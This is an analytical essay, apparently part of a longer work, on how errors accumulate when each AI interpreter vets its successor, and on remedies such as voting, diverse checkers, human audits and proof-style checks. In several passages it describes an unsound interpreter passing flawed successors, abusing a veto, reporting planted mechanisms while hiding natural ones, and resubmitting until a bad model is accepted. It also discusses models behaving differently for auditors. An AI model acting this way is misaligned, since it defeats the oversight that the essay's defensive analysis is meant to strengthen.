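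*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, offers striking evidence that a model can inherit traits from the model that produced its training data. The researchers told a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the data never mentioned animals. In another experiment, a misaligned model wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed those with sinister associations. The model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions.

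If M1 produces training data for M2, reading the data might not reveal what M2 is learning from it. In the simplest kind of chain, M1 doesn't contribute to M2's training, so it can't pass on errors this way. Where it does contribute, the two models also have to start from the same or nearly the same initial network, since Cloud and colleagues generally found no effect between different model families. A developer could prevent the problem by choosing interpreters from another family, though they would be somewhat less accurate.

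Models may also make more errors after reading earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and varied how many mistakes appeared in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model saw in what appeared to be its own past answers, the more it made. Larger models showed this effect too, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

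This would be relevant if M5 began its examination by reading M4's notes. But the experiment is weak evidence about a chain of models, because it concerns arithmetic within a single session and any serious interpreter would probably reason before answering. M5 could also easily take the precaution of writing its own account before seeing M4's.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a flaw can survive any number of generations even when every generation looks clean. His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. A new version of a compiler is usually translated by the previous one, much as M2 depends on M1's verdict.

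Thompson's trick had three steps.

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's code would notice this.
2. He made the compiler recognise when it was translating a new version of itself, and add both changes to the result.
3. He translated this altered compiler once, then deleted the changes from the code.

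From then on the code was clean, but each compiler built from it still contained the flaw, because the previous compiler put it back. Reading the code more carefully would not help, so the flaw's repair rate is zero for anyone who relies on the code and the compilers descended from the altered one.

An interpreter with a similar flaw would pass successors that had the same flaw, report them as clean, and reject the rest. This is the worse extreme assumed in the repair model. It would be harder to bring about than Thompson's trick, because his compiler only had to recognise one familiar program and insert a fixed piece of code. Even then, a thorough rewrite of that program might have defeated it. An unsound interpreter would have to recognise a suitable flaw in a stronger model with different internals, or influence the training enough to create one. A capable interpreter might manage this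 deliberately, but an accidental flaw would probably not copy itself so exactly.

David A. Wheeler published a remedy in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The investigator first translates the suspect compiler's clean code with a second compiler from an independent source. The resulting program should behave as the code specifies, though it will usually differ in detail from the suspect compiler. The investigator then uses this program to translate the same code again. If the suspect compiler doesn't contain Thompson's trick, the final result should match it bit for bit. Otherwise, the two will differ. The second compiler needn't be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

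Wheeler's method depends on the code fully describing what the compiler should do, and on the same code always producing the same program. A neural network has no such description. Training two models on the same data from different random starting points gives two different sets of numbers, and neither is correct. Developers could still use an unrelated interpreter to examine M4, then compare its account with M3's. But the accounts would differ in many harmless ways, and somebody would have to decide which differences mattered.

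### Measuring inheritance

Nobody appears to have measured the carry-over rate a or the repair rate for interpreters. Researchers could measure both by running two chains and training the first interpreter in only one of them to overlook a particular kind of mechanism. Both chains would then continue for several links with the same methods and training data. At every link, the researchers would plant that kind of mechanism in test models and count how often the current interpreter missed it.

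Both chains might get worse at finding the mechanism because the newer models were harder to read. The difference between their miss rates would therefore show how much of the original weakness had carried over. If the difference shrank by a fifth at each link, *a* would be 0.8 for that weakness. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with interpreters that help train their successors, and see whether *a* rises above 1.

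## Independent re-checks and redundancy

In the running example, a single interpreter examines each new model and misses 25% of disqualifying mechanisms. Developers could instead have several interpreters examine each model and combine their verdicts. If there are three interpreters and any one of them can reject the model, an unsound model passes only when all three miss the problem. If their misses are independent, this happens 25% × 25% × 25% ≈ 1.6% of the time, and the accumulated error after ten links falls from 40.1% to 3.1%.

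Requiring every interpreter to approve a model also causes more false alarms. If each interpreter independently rejects 5% of sound models, three of them together reject 14.3%. Other voting rules produce a different balance between false alarms and missed faults.

| Rule | Miss rate | Sound models rejected | Accumulated error after 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 25% | 5% | 40.1% |
| Two checks, any alarm rejects | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
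| Three checks, any alarm rejects | 1.6% | 14.3% | 3.1% |
| Three checks, majority decides | 15.6% | 0.7% | 27.2% |
| Three checks, only a unanimous alarm rejects | 57.8% | 0.01% | 70.7% |

A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but leaves most of the misses. That would be a good trade if both errors were equally harmful, but in a chain a miss is worse than a false alarm.

False alarms can still do damage indirectly. Out of 100 new models, the "any alarm" rule with three checks rejects about 31, of which 11 are sound. Developers who find that a third of the alarms are false may start to overrule them. It would be better to test each alarm, for instance by switching off the component the interpreter flagged. If a finding holds up under such tests, most of the checks don't need to agree on it.

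The "any alarm" rule also gives every interpreter a veto. An unsound interpreter could abuse it by rejecting every sound model until an unsound model passed. With a single examiner, the developers would offer five models on average before that happened. With two sound interpreters also checking, they would offer about 80, and would surely have become suspicious by then.

Voting can even make things worse. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) considers independent voters choosing among r possible answers, with every wrong answer equally likely. Adding voters helps only if each is right more than 1/r of the time, which means more than half the time for a pass-or-reject verdict. Some of today's models fall short of this. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, missed 83% of a stronger model's wrong maths solutions. Three independent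 checkers with that miss rate would miss 92% by majority vote, but 57% if one rejection were enough to reject a solution.

There are many more possible explanations than possible verdicts, so two independent interpreters that give the same explanation are probably right. But McAllister and colleagues point out that if one wrong explanation is much more likely than the others, agreement is weaker evidence, as it is when there are few possible answers.

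### Shared blind spots

The figures in the table assume that when one interpreter misses a mechanism, the others are no more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that 30% of each interpreter's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because none of them tries the rare inputs that activate a certain kind of circuit. Then 7.5% of disqualifying mechanisms (30% of the 25% that each interpreter misses) escape every interpreter, however many there are. The table assumes that the other misses are independent and that an alarm from any interpreter is enough to reject the model.

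| Number of checks | Miss rate, all independent | Miss rate, 30% shared | Accumulated error after 10 links, all independent | Accumulated error after 10 links, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 14.0% |

Interpreters added after the third would catch few additional disqualifying mechanisms but would raise more false alarms. Five interpreters would reject 22.6% of sound models. Making the interpreters less alike would help much more. If only 10% of misses were shared, three checks would miss 3.7% of disqualifying mechanisms and the accumulated error would be 7.2%.

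A weak interpreter can therefore be worth adding if it is different enough. If the first interpreter misses 25% of mechanisms and the second independently misses 40%, together they miss 10%. A close relative of the first might also miss 25%, but if 60% of those misses were shared, the pair would miss 16.2%. This is an argument for using interpreters from other model families, even though they read a model's internals less accurately.

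A panel of checkers fails only if all of them miss the same error, so it is weaker when their misses tend to occur together. Testing each checker separately does not reveal this, because the separate miss rates of three checkers don't show how often all three miss the same thing. Between links in the chain, by contrast, the accumulated error is lower when failures tend to occur together.

Developers can measure the joint miss rate directly by planting mechanisms in test models and counting how many the whole panel misses. This works for rates of several percent, but confirming a rate of 0.1% would take thousands of planted mechanisms. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA describe the same problem in safety-critical software. Such software must fail so rarely that experiments can't justify the assumption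 that separately written programs fail independently.

### Von Neumann's circuits

Under the right conditions, redundancy can stop errors from accumulating, however long the process. Von Neumann showed this in 1952 for circuits made of unreliable parts. Evans and Schulman (2003) explain his method in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. The circuit alternates levels of ordinary computation with levels that only correct errors. Each gate in a correcting level takes three separate copies of the same yes/no value and outputs the majority value.

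The gate is unreliable too, and outputs the opposite answer with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, then

chance that the output is wrong = (1 − ε) × (a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε × ((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

The first part covers cases where at least two inputs are wrong and the gate works, and the second covers cases where at least two are right and the gate fails. For small errors, the total is close to ε + 3a², so the vote removes nearly all of the input error and the gate adds a small error.

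Suppose ε is 1% and the initial inputs are correct. The chance of a wrong output is 1% after the first level and 1.03% after the second, and it stays at about 1.03% however many levels follow. If each gate passed on a single value with the same 1% noise, the answer would be wrong 9% of the time after ten gates and 43% of the time after 100.

The error settles at 5.9% if ε is 5%, and at 31% if ε is 15%. Once ε reaches one sixth, the output of a three-input majority gate is always less reliable than its inputs, and the error drifts towards 50%. Von Neumann's construction needed gates with less than 0.73% noise, but he suspected that the true limit was one sixth. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved this in 1991 for circuits of three-input gates in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs,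 the limit is 23.3%.

The second premise of the multiplication argument doesn't hold for such a circuit, because its final output can be right even if many of its parts have failed. An equivalent chain would have three interpreters in every generation. All three would examine each candidate for the next generation and vote, so two sound interpreters could outvote an unsound one.

The three inputs to each vote have to fail independently, so in the circuit each comes from a separate copy of everything before it. Ten levels of voting therefore need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies of the starting value. Developing tens of thousands of separate models would be much more expensive than copying an electrical signal.

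A design that uses fewer resources would have the same three interpreters judge all three of their successors. But two unsound interpreters could approve three unsound successors, leaving no sound interpreters to outvote them. In the running example, with independent checks and majority votes, unsound interpreters would hold a majority by the tenth link in 4.5% of chains and by the fiftieth in 21%. These rates are much lower than the 40.1% and 92.3% for a single line of interpreters, but they still grow as the chain gets longer.

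### Random failures and bad inputs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar remedy for AI systems in 2016, a step called reliability amplification. It was meant to offset the risk that builds up when a capable system is made out of many weaker agents. If the system needs ten agents and each has a 1% chance of going bad, the whole has nearly a 10% chance of going bad. Using that system as a component of a larger one would raise the chance again.

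In the simplest version of redundancy, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each agent then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If it takes two bad agents to corrupt the result and each agent fails 1% of the time, the group fails about 0.03% of the time.

Christiano calls this roughly the best case, because it depends on the good agents recognising one another's good suggestions. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the good agents can't tell which answers are good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Interpreters could face this problem too, since three correct accounts of the same model might describe it in very different terms. The agents also need similar abilities, because a bad agent much cleverer than the other two could steer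 them towards a choice whose flaws they wouldn't notice.

Reliability amplification helps when an agent fails by chance and another copy of it would probably have done better. It doesn't help with an input on which every copy is likely to fail. If each of three copies has an 80% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time.

An interpreter's input is the model it examines. If M4 has a miss rate of 25%, it might miss any given mechanism a quarter of the time, and running it three times would cut the miss rate to 1.6%. Or it might miss the same quarter of all mechanisms every time, and running it again would not help. Someone who ran each test only once could not tell which was the case.

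The AuditBench agent was somewhere in between. Using conversation alone, it missed one planted behaviour in 4 of 64 runs and another in 47, an average miss rate of 40%. Three independent runs would almost never all miss the first behaviour, but they would all miss the second about 40% of the time, which averages to 20% across the two. Cubing the average miss rate for a single run gives only 6%. Repeated runs therefore help less than one would predict from the average miss rate, even if the runs on each behaviour are independent.

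Christiano called the second problem security amplification, which aims to make inputs that cause bad behaviour much harder to find. One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees a certain phrase. He suggested dividing the input into small pieces, so that no copy of the agent reads the whole phrase, and having many copies work out the meaning together. He later added that this technique can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Interpreters might similarly divide a model between them, but they could then miss a mechanism spread across several parts.

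### How often checkers make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested whether separately written programs fail independently since the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides each output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each program on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent,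 and on two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

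Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using the same specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance test. The programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake was in the geometry of the smallest circle that contains three points. It appeared in programs from several companies' tools and in all three languages.

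Voting still helped by removing the unusual failures of bad programs, but it left the failures that many programs shared. A single program failed an average of 387 cases, while majority votes among three failed an average of 131. The worst program failed 10,469 cases, but no group of three failed more than 419. There were also 419 joint failures within each of the three languages, so a shared mistake probably sets the limit.

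The gain was smaller on a wider range of programming problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%.

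Models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

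*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when it controlled for those models' accuracy. If the trend holds for interpreters, the shared part of the miss rate could grow along the chain while the total falls. Extra checks would then help developers less at the links where they most needed them.

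A panel of AI judges can be worth surprisingly few independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings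 of ambiguous sentences.

In the running example, a 30% shared blind spot gives a correlation of only 0.24. A correlation of 0.39 would require about 46% of misses to be shared. Three checks would then miss 11.8% of disqualifying mechanisms, and the accumulated error after ten links would be 21.3%.

A panel that includes weaker judges can even do worse than its best judge alone, as Kohli's did on two other sets of sentences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares juries, which take the middle of several AI judges' scores, with the most accurate single judge. No jury was clearly better on any of seven sets of tasks.

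*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who could recognise the right answer among the 15 would therefore have done far better than the vote. A multiple-choice answer carries little evidence of whether it is right, but an interpreter that finds a disqualifying mechanism can demonstrate it by experiment. In a chain, pooling findings and testing each one should therefore work better than taking a majority vote.

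None of these studies measured interpreters. Reading a model's internals may produce more varied mistakes than answering questions, or the mistakes may overlap even more if all the interpreters use the same tools.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has nevertheless produced one very long run without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The 20-disc solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

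The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and it had to give the next move and the resulting position. Copies kept answering until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Their system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these suggested that the model had become confused. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing answer, the winning answer is right with probability

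1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With one error per 1,000 votes and a lead of three, the chance of even one wrong move in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

This rule would also suit the running example if repeated checks were independent. Interpreters would keep checking a model until "pass" or "reject" was three votes ahead. They would miss 3.6% of unsound models and wrongly reject about one sound model in 7,000, using an average of 5.6 checks for an unsound model and 3.3 for a sound one. The miss rate would be slightly higher than with three checks and an "any alarm" rule, but there would be almost no false alarms.

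The puzzle had several features that a chain of interpreters lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, so each copy only had to carry out one small step. Every step had exactly one correct answer, which made votes easy to compare, and the moves were all about equally hard. Most importantly, the errors were close to random. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both.

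Even here, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding confused answers helped mainly by reducing how often two copies got the same move wrong. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could defeat the method. They leave tasks that require new ideas to future work. Deciding whether M5 is fit to be an interpreter is such a task. If M4's copies all overlook the same circuit, the first three votes will all be "pass", giving it a three-vote lead.

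Some parts of an interpreter's work are more like the puzzle because they have one exact answer, such as checking whether a feature was active on a given word or measuring how much a prediction changes when a component is turned off. Voting could make millions of such measurements reliable, but choosing which measurements to make would remain the weak point.

### Estimating what every checker missed

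Comparing what two checkers find can also give a rough idea of how many errors both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one interpreter finds 20 mechanisms in a model and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second found half of the first one's 20. If it finds half of everything, its 15 are half of the total, so the model has about 30 mechanisms. Together the two interpreters found 25, so they missed about five. The general formula is

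estimated total = finds of the first × finds of the second / finds in common

This reverses the independence test from the programming studies. Nogueira and colleagues knew how many test cases there were and calculated how many failures two programs should share by chance. Here the calculation starts from the known overlap and estimates the unknown total.

The estimate depends on the interpreters being independent, so shared blind spots make it too low. Suppose the model has another 10 mechanisms that neither interpreter can detect. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, so the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 40 and the interpreters have missed 15 instead of five. A milder version of the problem arises if some mechanisms are easy for both to find, because the larger overlap makes the search look more complete than it is.

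Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the interpreters search different parts of the model, they will share few finds even if each searches its own part well. False explanations also raise the estimate. If four of the second interpreter's 15 finds were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 30 to 22, so developers should test the finds before counting them.

The method is also of limited use for deciding whether to accept a model. An interpreter that finds a disqualifying mechanism will reject the model, so when a model passes, there are no such findings to compare. The estimate then covers only ordinary mechanisms, and disqualifying ones may be harder to find, especially if the model is hiding them. Developers could test this by planting mechanisms of both kinds in a model. If the interpreters found nine in ten of the ordinary ones but only half of the disqualifying ones, the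 overlap would make the search for disqualifying mechanisms look much more thorough than it was.

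## Fresh human audits

People might notice a mechanism that all the AI interpreters miss, because people may have different blind spots. A human audit is fresh if it observes the current model, or tests a prediction about it, without relying on the chain's earlier verdicts. For example, people could switch off a component of M6 that M5 described. If M6's output then changes as the description predicts, they have new evidence about M6, which they wouldn't get from only reading M5's report.

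Many audits would be only partly fresh. Suppose M5 labels a million features in M6, and people study the ones with worrying labels. They are studying M6 directly, but M5's labels determine which features they see. If M5 has labelled a deceptive feature as ordinary role-play, nobody will check it. People can avoid this by choosing features at random.

### What audits do to the total

Suppose people audit every model that an interpreter passes, and each audit catches half of the interpreter's misses. This halves the miss rate, so the accumulated error after ten links in the running example falls from 40.1% to 22.4%. But the error still grows with the length of the chain and reaches 71.8% after 50 links.

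Audits can do more if they also expose failures from earlier links. In the worse extreme, an unsound interpreter makes all its successors unsound, so if M6 is unsound and the audit misses it, M7 will be unsound too. Auditing again doesn't help if the auditors would overlook the same flaw in M7. But if each audit has an independent 50% chance of finding the problem, a failure is unlikely to survive many links. The audits then provide a repair rate, and the chance that the current model is unsound levels off.

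| Human audits | Current model unsound after 10 links | After 50 links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| At every link, catching half of new failures only | 22.4% | 71.8% |
| At every fifth link, catching half of all unsound models | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| At every link, catching half of all unsound models | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The figures for audits at every fifth link apply just after an audit. By the next audit, the chance in a long chain has risen to about 37%. Even with an audit at every link, the chance that the chain has failed at some point reaches 71.8% after 50 links.

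These repairs require developers to check the models that came before the one in which they found the flaw. Without audits, M6 has a 22.6% chance of being unsound, and in 82% of those cases M5 was already unsound. If developers replaced only M6, an unsound interpreter, M5, would usually choose the replacement.

### How many tests it takes

Audits can also use planted mechanisms to measure how often an interpreter misses things. An interpreter with a miss rate of m finds all of n randomly chosen mechanisms with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so if the interpreter finds everything, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

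upper bound ≈ 3 / n

In the running example, the miss rate must be at most 0.5% to keep the accumulated error over ten links to 1%. To show that it is, the testers need to plant about 600 mechanisms, and the interpreter has to find them all. If it misses one, the testers need about 950 in total, and if it misses two, they need about 1,260.

A good interpreter could easily fail. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the maximum acceptable rate, would miss at least one of 600 mechanisms 45% of the time. The developers would then have to pay for more tests or reject an interpreter that was good enough.

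The planted mechanisms also have to differ from one another. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built contain only 14 kinds of behaviour. If an interpreter found the flaw in all 56, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5%, counting each model as a separate test. But if an interpreter that detects a behaviour in one model always detects it in the others that have it, there are only 14 separate tests, and the upper bound is 19%.

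Each link also has a new interpreter, so a ten-link chain needs about 6,000 tests. AI models could plant the mechanisms cheaply. But if those models came from the chain, the audit would no longer be fresh, because an unsound model could plant only the kinds of flaws its successors were good at finding.

### Reviewing a random sample

People can also check the interpreter's explanations of the model it has just examined. Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample, such as 5% of all explanations, covering different types of feature and levels of difficulty. The experts should not know whether an explanation came from the random sample, was flagged by an automated check, or had already passed other tests.

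A 5% sample of explanations has a 5% chance of including a flaw that is visible in only one of them. The chance rises to about 50% if the flaw is visible in 14 explanations, and to about 95% if it is visible in 59. Reviewers must also recognise the flaw, and if they do so only half the time, it must be visible in about 119 explanations to have a 95% chance of being found.

A human audit would take a lot of work, but it is feasible. For a model with a million features, a 5% sample is 50,000 explanations. The experts in the DECODE study judged between 69 and 84 items an hour. At that rate, the review would take roughly 600 to 725 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. A team could do it in a few weeks. But if the developers added a link to the chain every month, they would need several experts working on audits full time.

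Checking a random sample of explanations can reveal false ones but not missed mechanisms, which have no explanation to sample. To look for those, people have to sample the model itself, for example by picking components or inputs at random and checking whether the interpreter's account covers what happens.

Barez and colleagues combine the human review with other safeguards. The automated system explains the same features several times, with different settings or different explaining models, and any disagreement triggers a review. Auditors also test the system on trick features designed to produce a wrong explanation, and on features whose function people already know. The system has to report its confidence and an estimated error rate with its findings. Regulators would treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it had passed a human check or an experiment.

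This is a proposal, and how well it would work depends mostly on the reviewers. The trick features and known answers are especially useful because they also test the reviewers. If reviewers approve a wrong explanation that the auditors planted, their approval of the other explanations is less reliable.

### What testing can't show

Some failure rates are too low to measure with any practical test. Aircraft and nuclear plants need software with a failure probability of around one in a billion for a mission of a few hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

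Testers who fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the trend may still need decades of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take 22 billion test cases on average, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times the program's normal speed.

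The same difficulty arises with an interpreter. If it misses one mechanism out of 600 and the developers retrain it, the 600 results describe the old interpreter. The developers can rerun all the tests or assume that the retraining helped and did no harm elsewhere.

A short chain with a modest target largely avoids this problem, because 600 tests per link is feasible. A stricter target requires many more. If a chain added a link every six months and a fifth of new models were unsound, it would need a miss rate below 1 in 4,000 to match the US limit on core damage in nuclear reactors, which is 1 in 10,000 per year. Demonstrating that rate would take 12,000 planted mechanisms per link, with no misses. Even then, natural mechanisms might be harder to find than planted ones.

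### The links where people are weakest

People can examine M2 fairly well, but they may barely be able to examine M10. Human audits are therefore likely to be weakest late in the chain, where the models are most powerful and the most errors may have built up.

Audits can keep the error bounded only if the share of unsound models they catch doesn't shrink toward zero. Suppose an audit catches half of all unsound models at the first link, and this share falls by a fifth at each later link. By the tenth link, audits catch less than 7%, and the chance that the current model is unsound is 21.6%. It would be 4.8% if audits still caught half. After 50 links it is about 88%, close to the 92.3% for a chain with no audits.

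The auditors face practical difficulties too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed several sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, so a million documents are as useless to them as none. He and the law professor Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who share an office with the developers will become reluctant to criticise them.

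The model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports an experiment by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but changed who they seemed to be talking to. When the person appeared to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

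Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of conversations can't reveal problems that haven't happened yet. Random sampling is good for estimating how common a known kind of behaviour is, but it will probably miss a mechanism that activates only on a rare trigger.

### Audits that don't require understanding

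People can test a claim about M10 without understanding M10. One way is to predict the effect of an experiment and then run it. For example, to test M9's claim that a component makes M10 more likely to agree with the user, people can switch the component off and count how often M10 agrees. If 60 randomly chosen claims all pass, the share of false claims is probably below 5%.

Someone other than M9 should make these predictions, based on M9's account of M10. M9 might predict the result correctly from its own knowledge of M10 even if its account is misleading. M1 would be a natural choice because people verified it directly, but it may be unable to follow an explanation of a much more capable model. People must also be able to measure the outcome. They can count how often M10 agrees with a user, but they may be unable to judge whether its plan for a new experiment has become more deceptive.

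Testing predictions of M10's overall behaviour sometimes reveals what M9 left out, while testing claims does not. If a missing mechanism affects one ordinary input in 20, people have a 95% chance of seeing its effect by testing about 60 random inputs. If it affects one in a million, they need about three million inputs for the same chance.

People can also get around this problem by planting mechanisms in a model. They know a planted mechanism is there even if they could never have found it themselves, so they can measure M9's skill at finding mechanisms in models that nobody can read. This test is less informative about M9's honesty, because an unsound M9 that could tell planted mechanisms from natural ones could report every planted one and omit a natural one. The measured miss rate would then be zero, even though the true rate could be 100% for the mechanisms that mattered.

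### Checks with a known error

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes a stricter approach, in which people accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and a person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake. Then

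chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

The person multiplies these bounds together as the claim passes each check, and accepts the claim once the product is below a preset limit, such as 5%. If q and c are right at every step, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below that limit, however cleverly the AI system argues.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI model has marked as having no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and checks requirements at random against the original records. If one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, more than 300 checks have to pass before the chance of accepting such a schedule is below 5%.

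Some short checks can catch errors more reliably than redoing the whole calculation. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while doing the whole multiplication once leaves a 6.2% chance, because people make mistakes in long calculations. The example assumes the human error rates, and nobody has yet tested the method on human reviewers.

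If people could check M9's verdicts in this way, with a 5% limit, the miss rate would be at most 5% and the accumulated error in the running example at most 9.6% after ten links. The bound would hold even if M9 were trying to deceive them, but it covers only one review of one fixed claim. An unsound M9 that could revise its account and try again 20 times might have a 64% chance of getting a bad model accepted.

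A larger problem is that nobody can list the requirements for "M10 has no disqualifying mechanism". Suppose people check M10's million features at random instead. If the mechanism would be visible in 1% of them, about 330 checks are enough. If it would be visible in only one, they need about 3.3 million checks, which would take one person more than 20 years at the speed of the DECODE experts. If it isn't visible in any single feature, no number of checks will find it. The paper warns that its guarantees may not extend to claims about how a program behaves on every input.

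The method therefore suits narrower claims, such as the effect of one component on a fixed set of inputs. People would still have to decide which narrow claims would together be enough to show that M10 is safe to use as an interpreter.

The paper also simulates what can go wrong without such checks. One AI model questioned another about its answers and decided whether to accept them. On one set of difficult science questions, the questioner accepted 67% of correct initial answers unchanged and 15% of wrong ones. On a harder set, with the same pair of models, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. The questions had become too difficult for it to filter out errors usefully. Human auditors might also reach a point in the chain where the answers are too difficult for them to judge, and they might not notice.

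### Confirmation bias

People who do their own research can still end up agreeing with the model. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which 106 people each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without AI.

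After this research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of a group paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. *Confirmation bias* suggests that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's argument, even though the answer could still be wrong.

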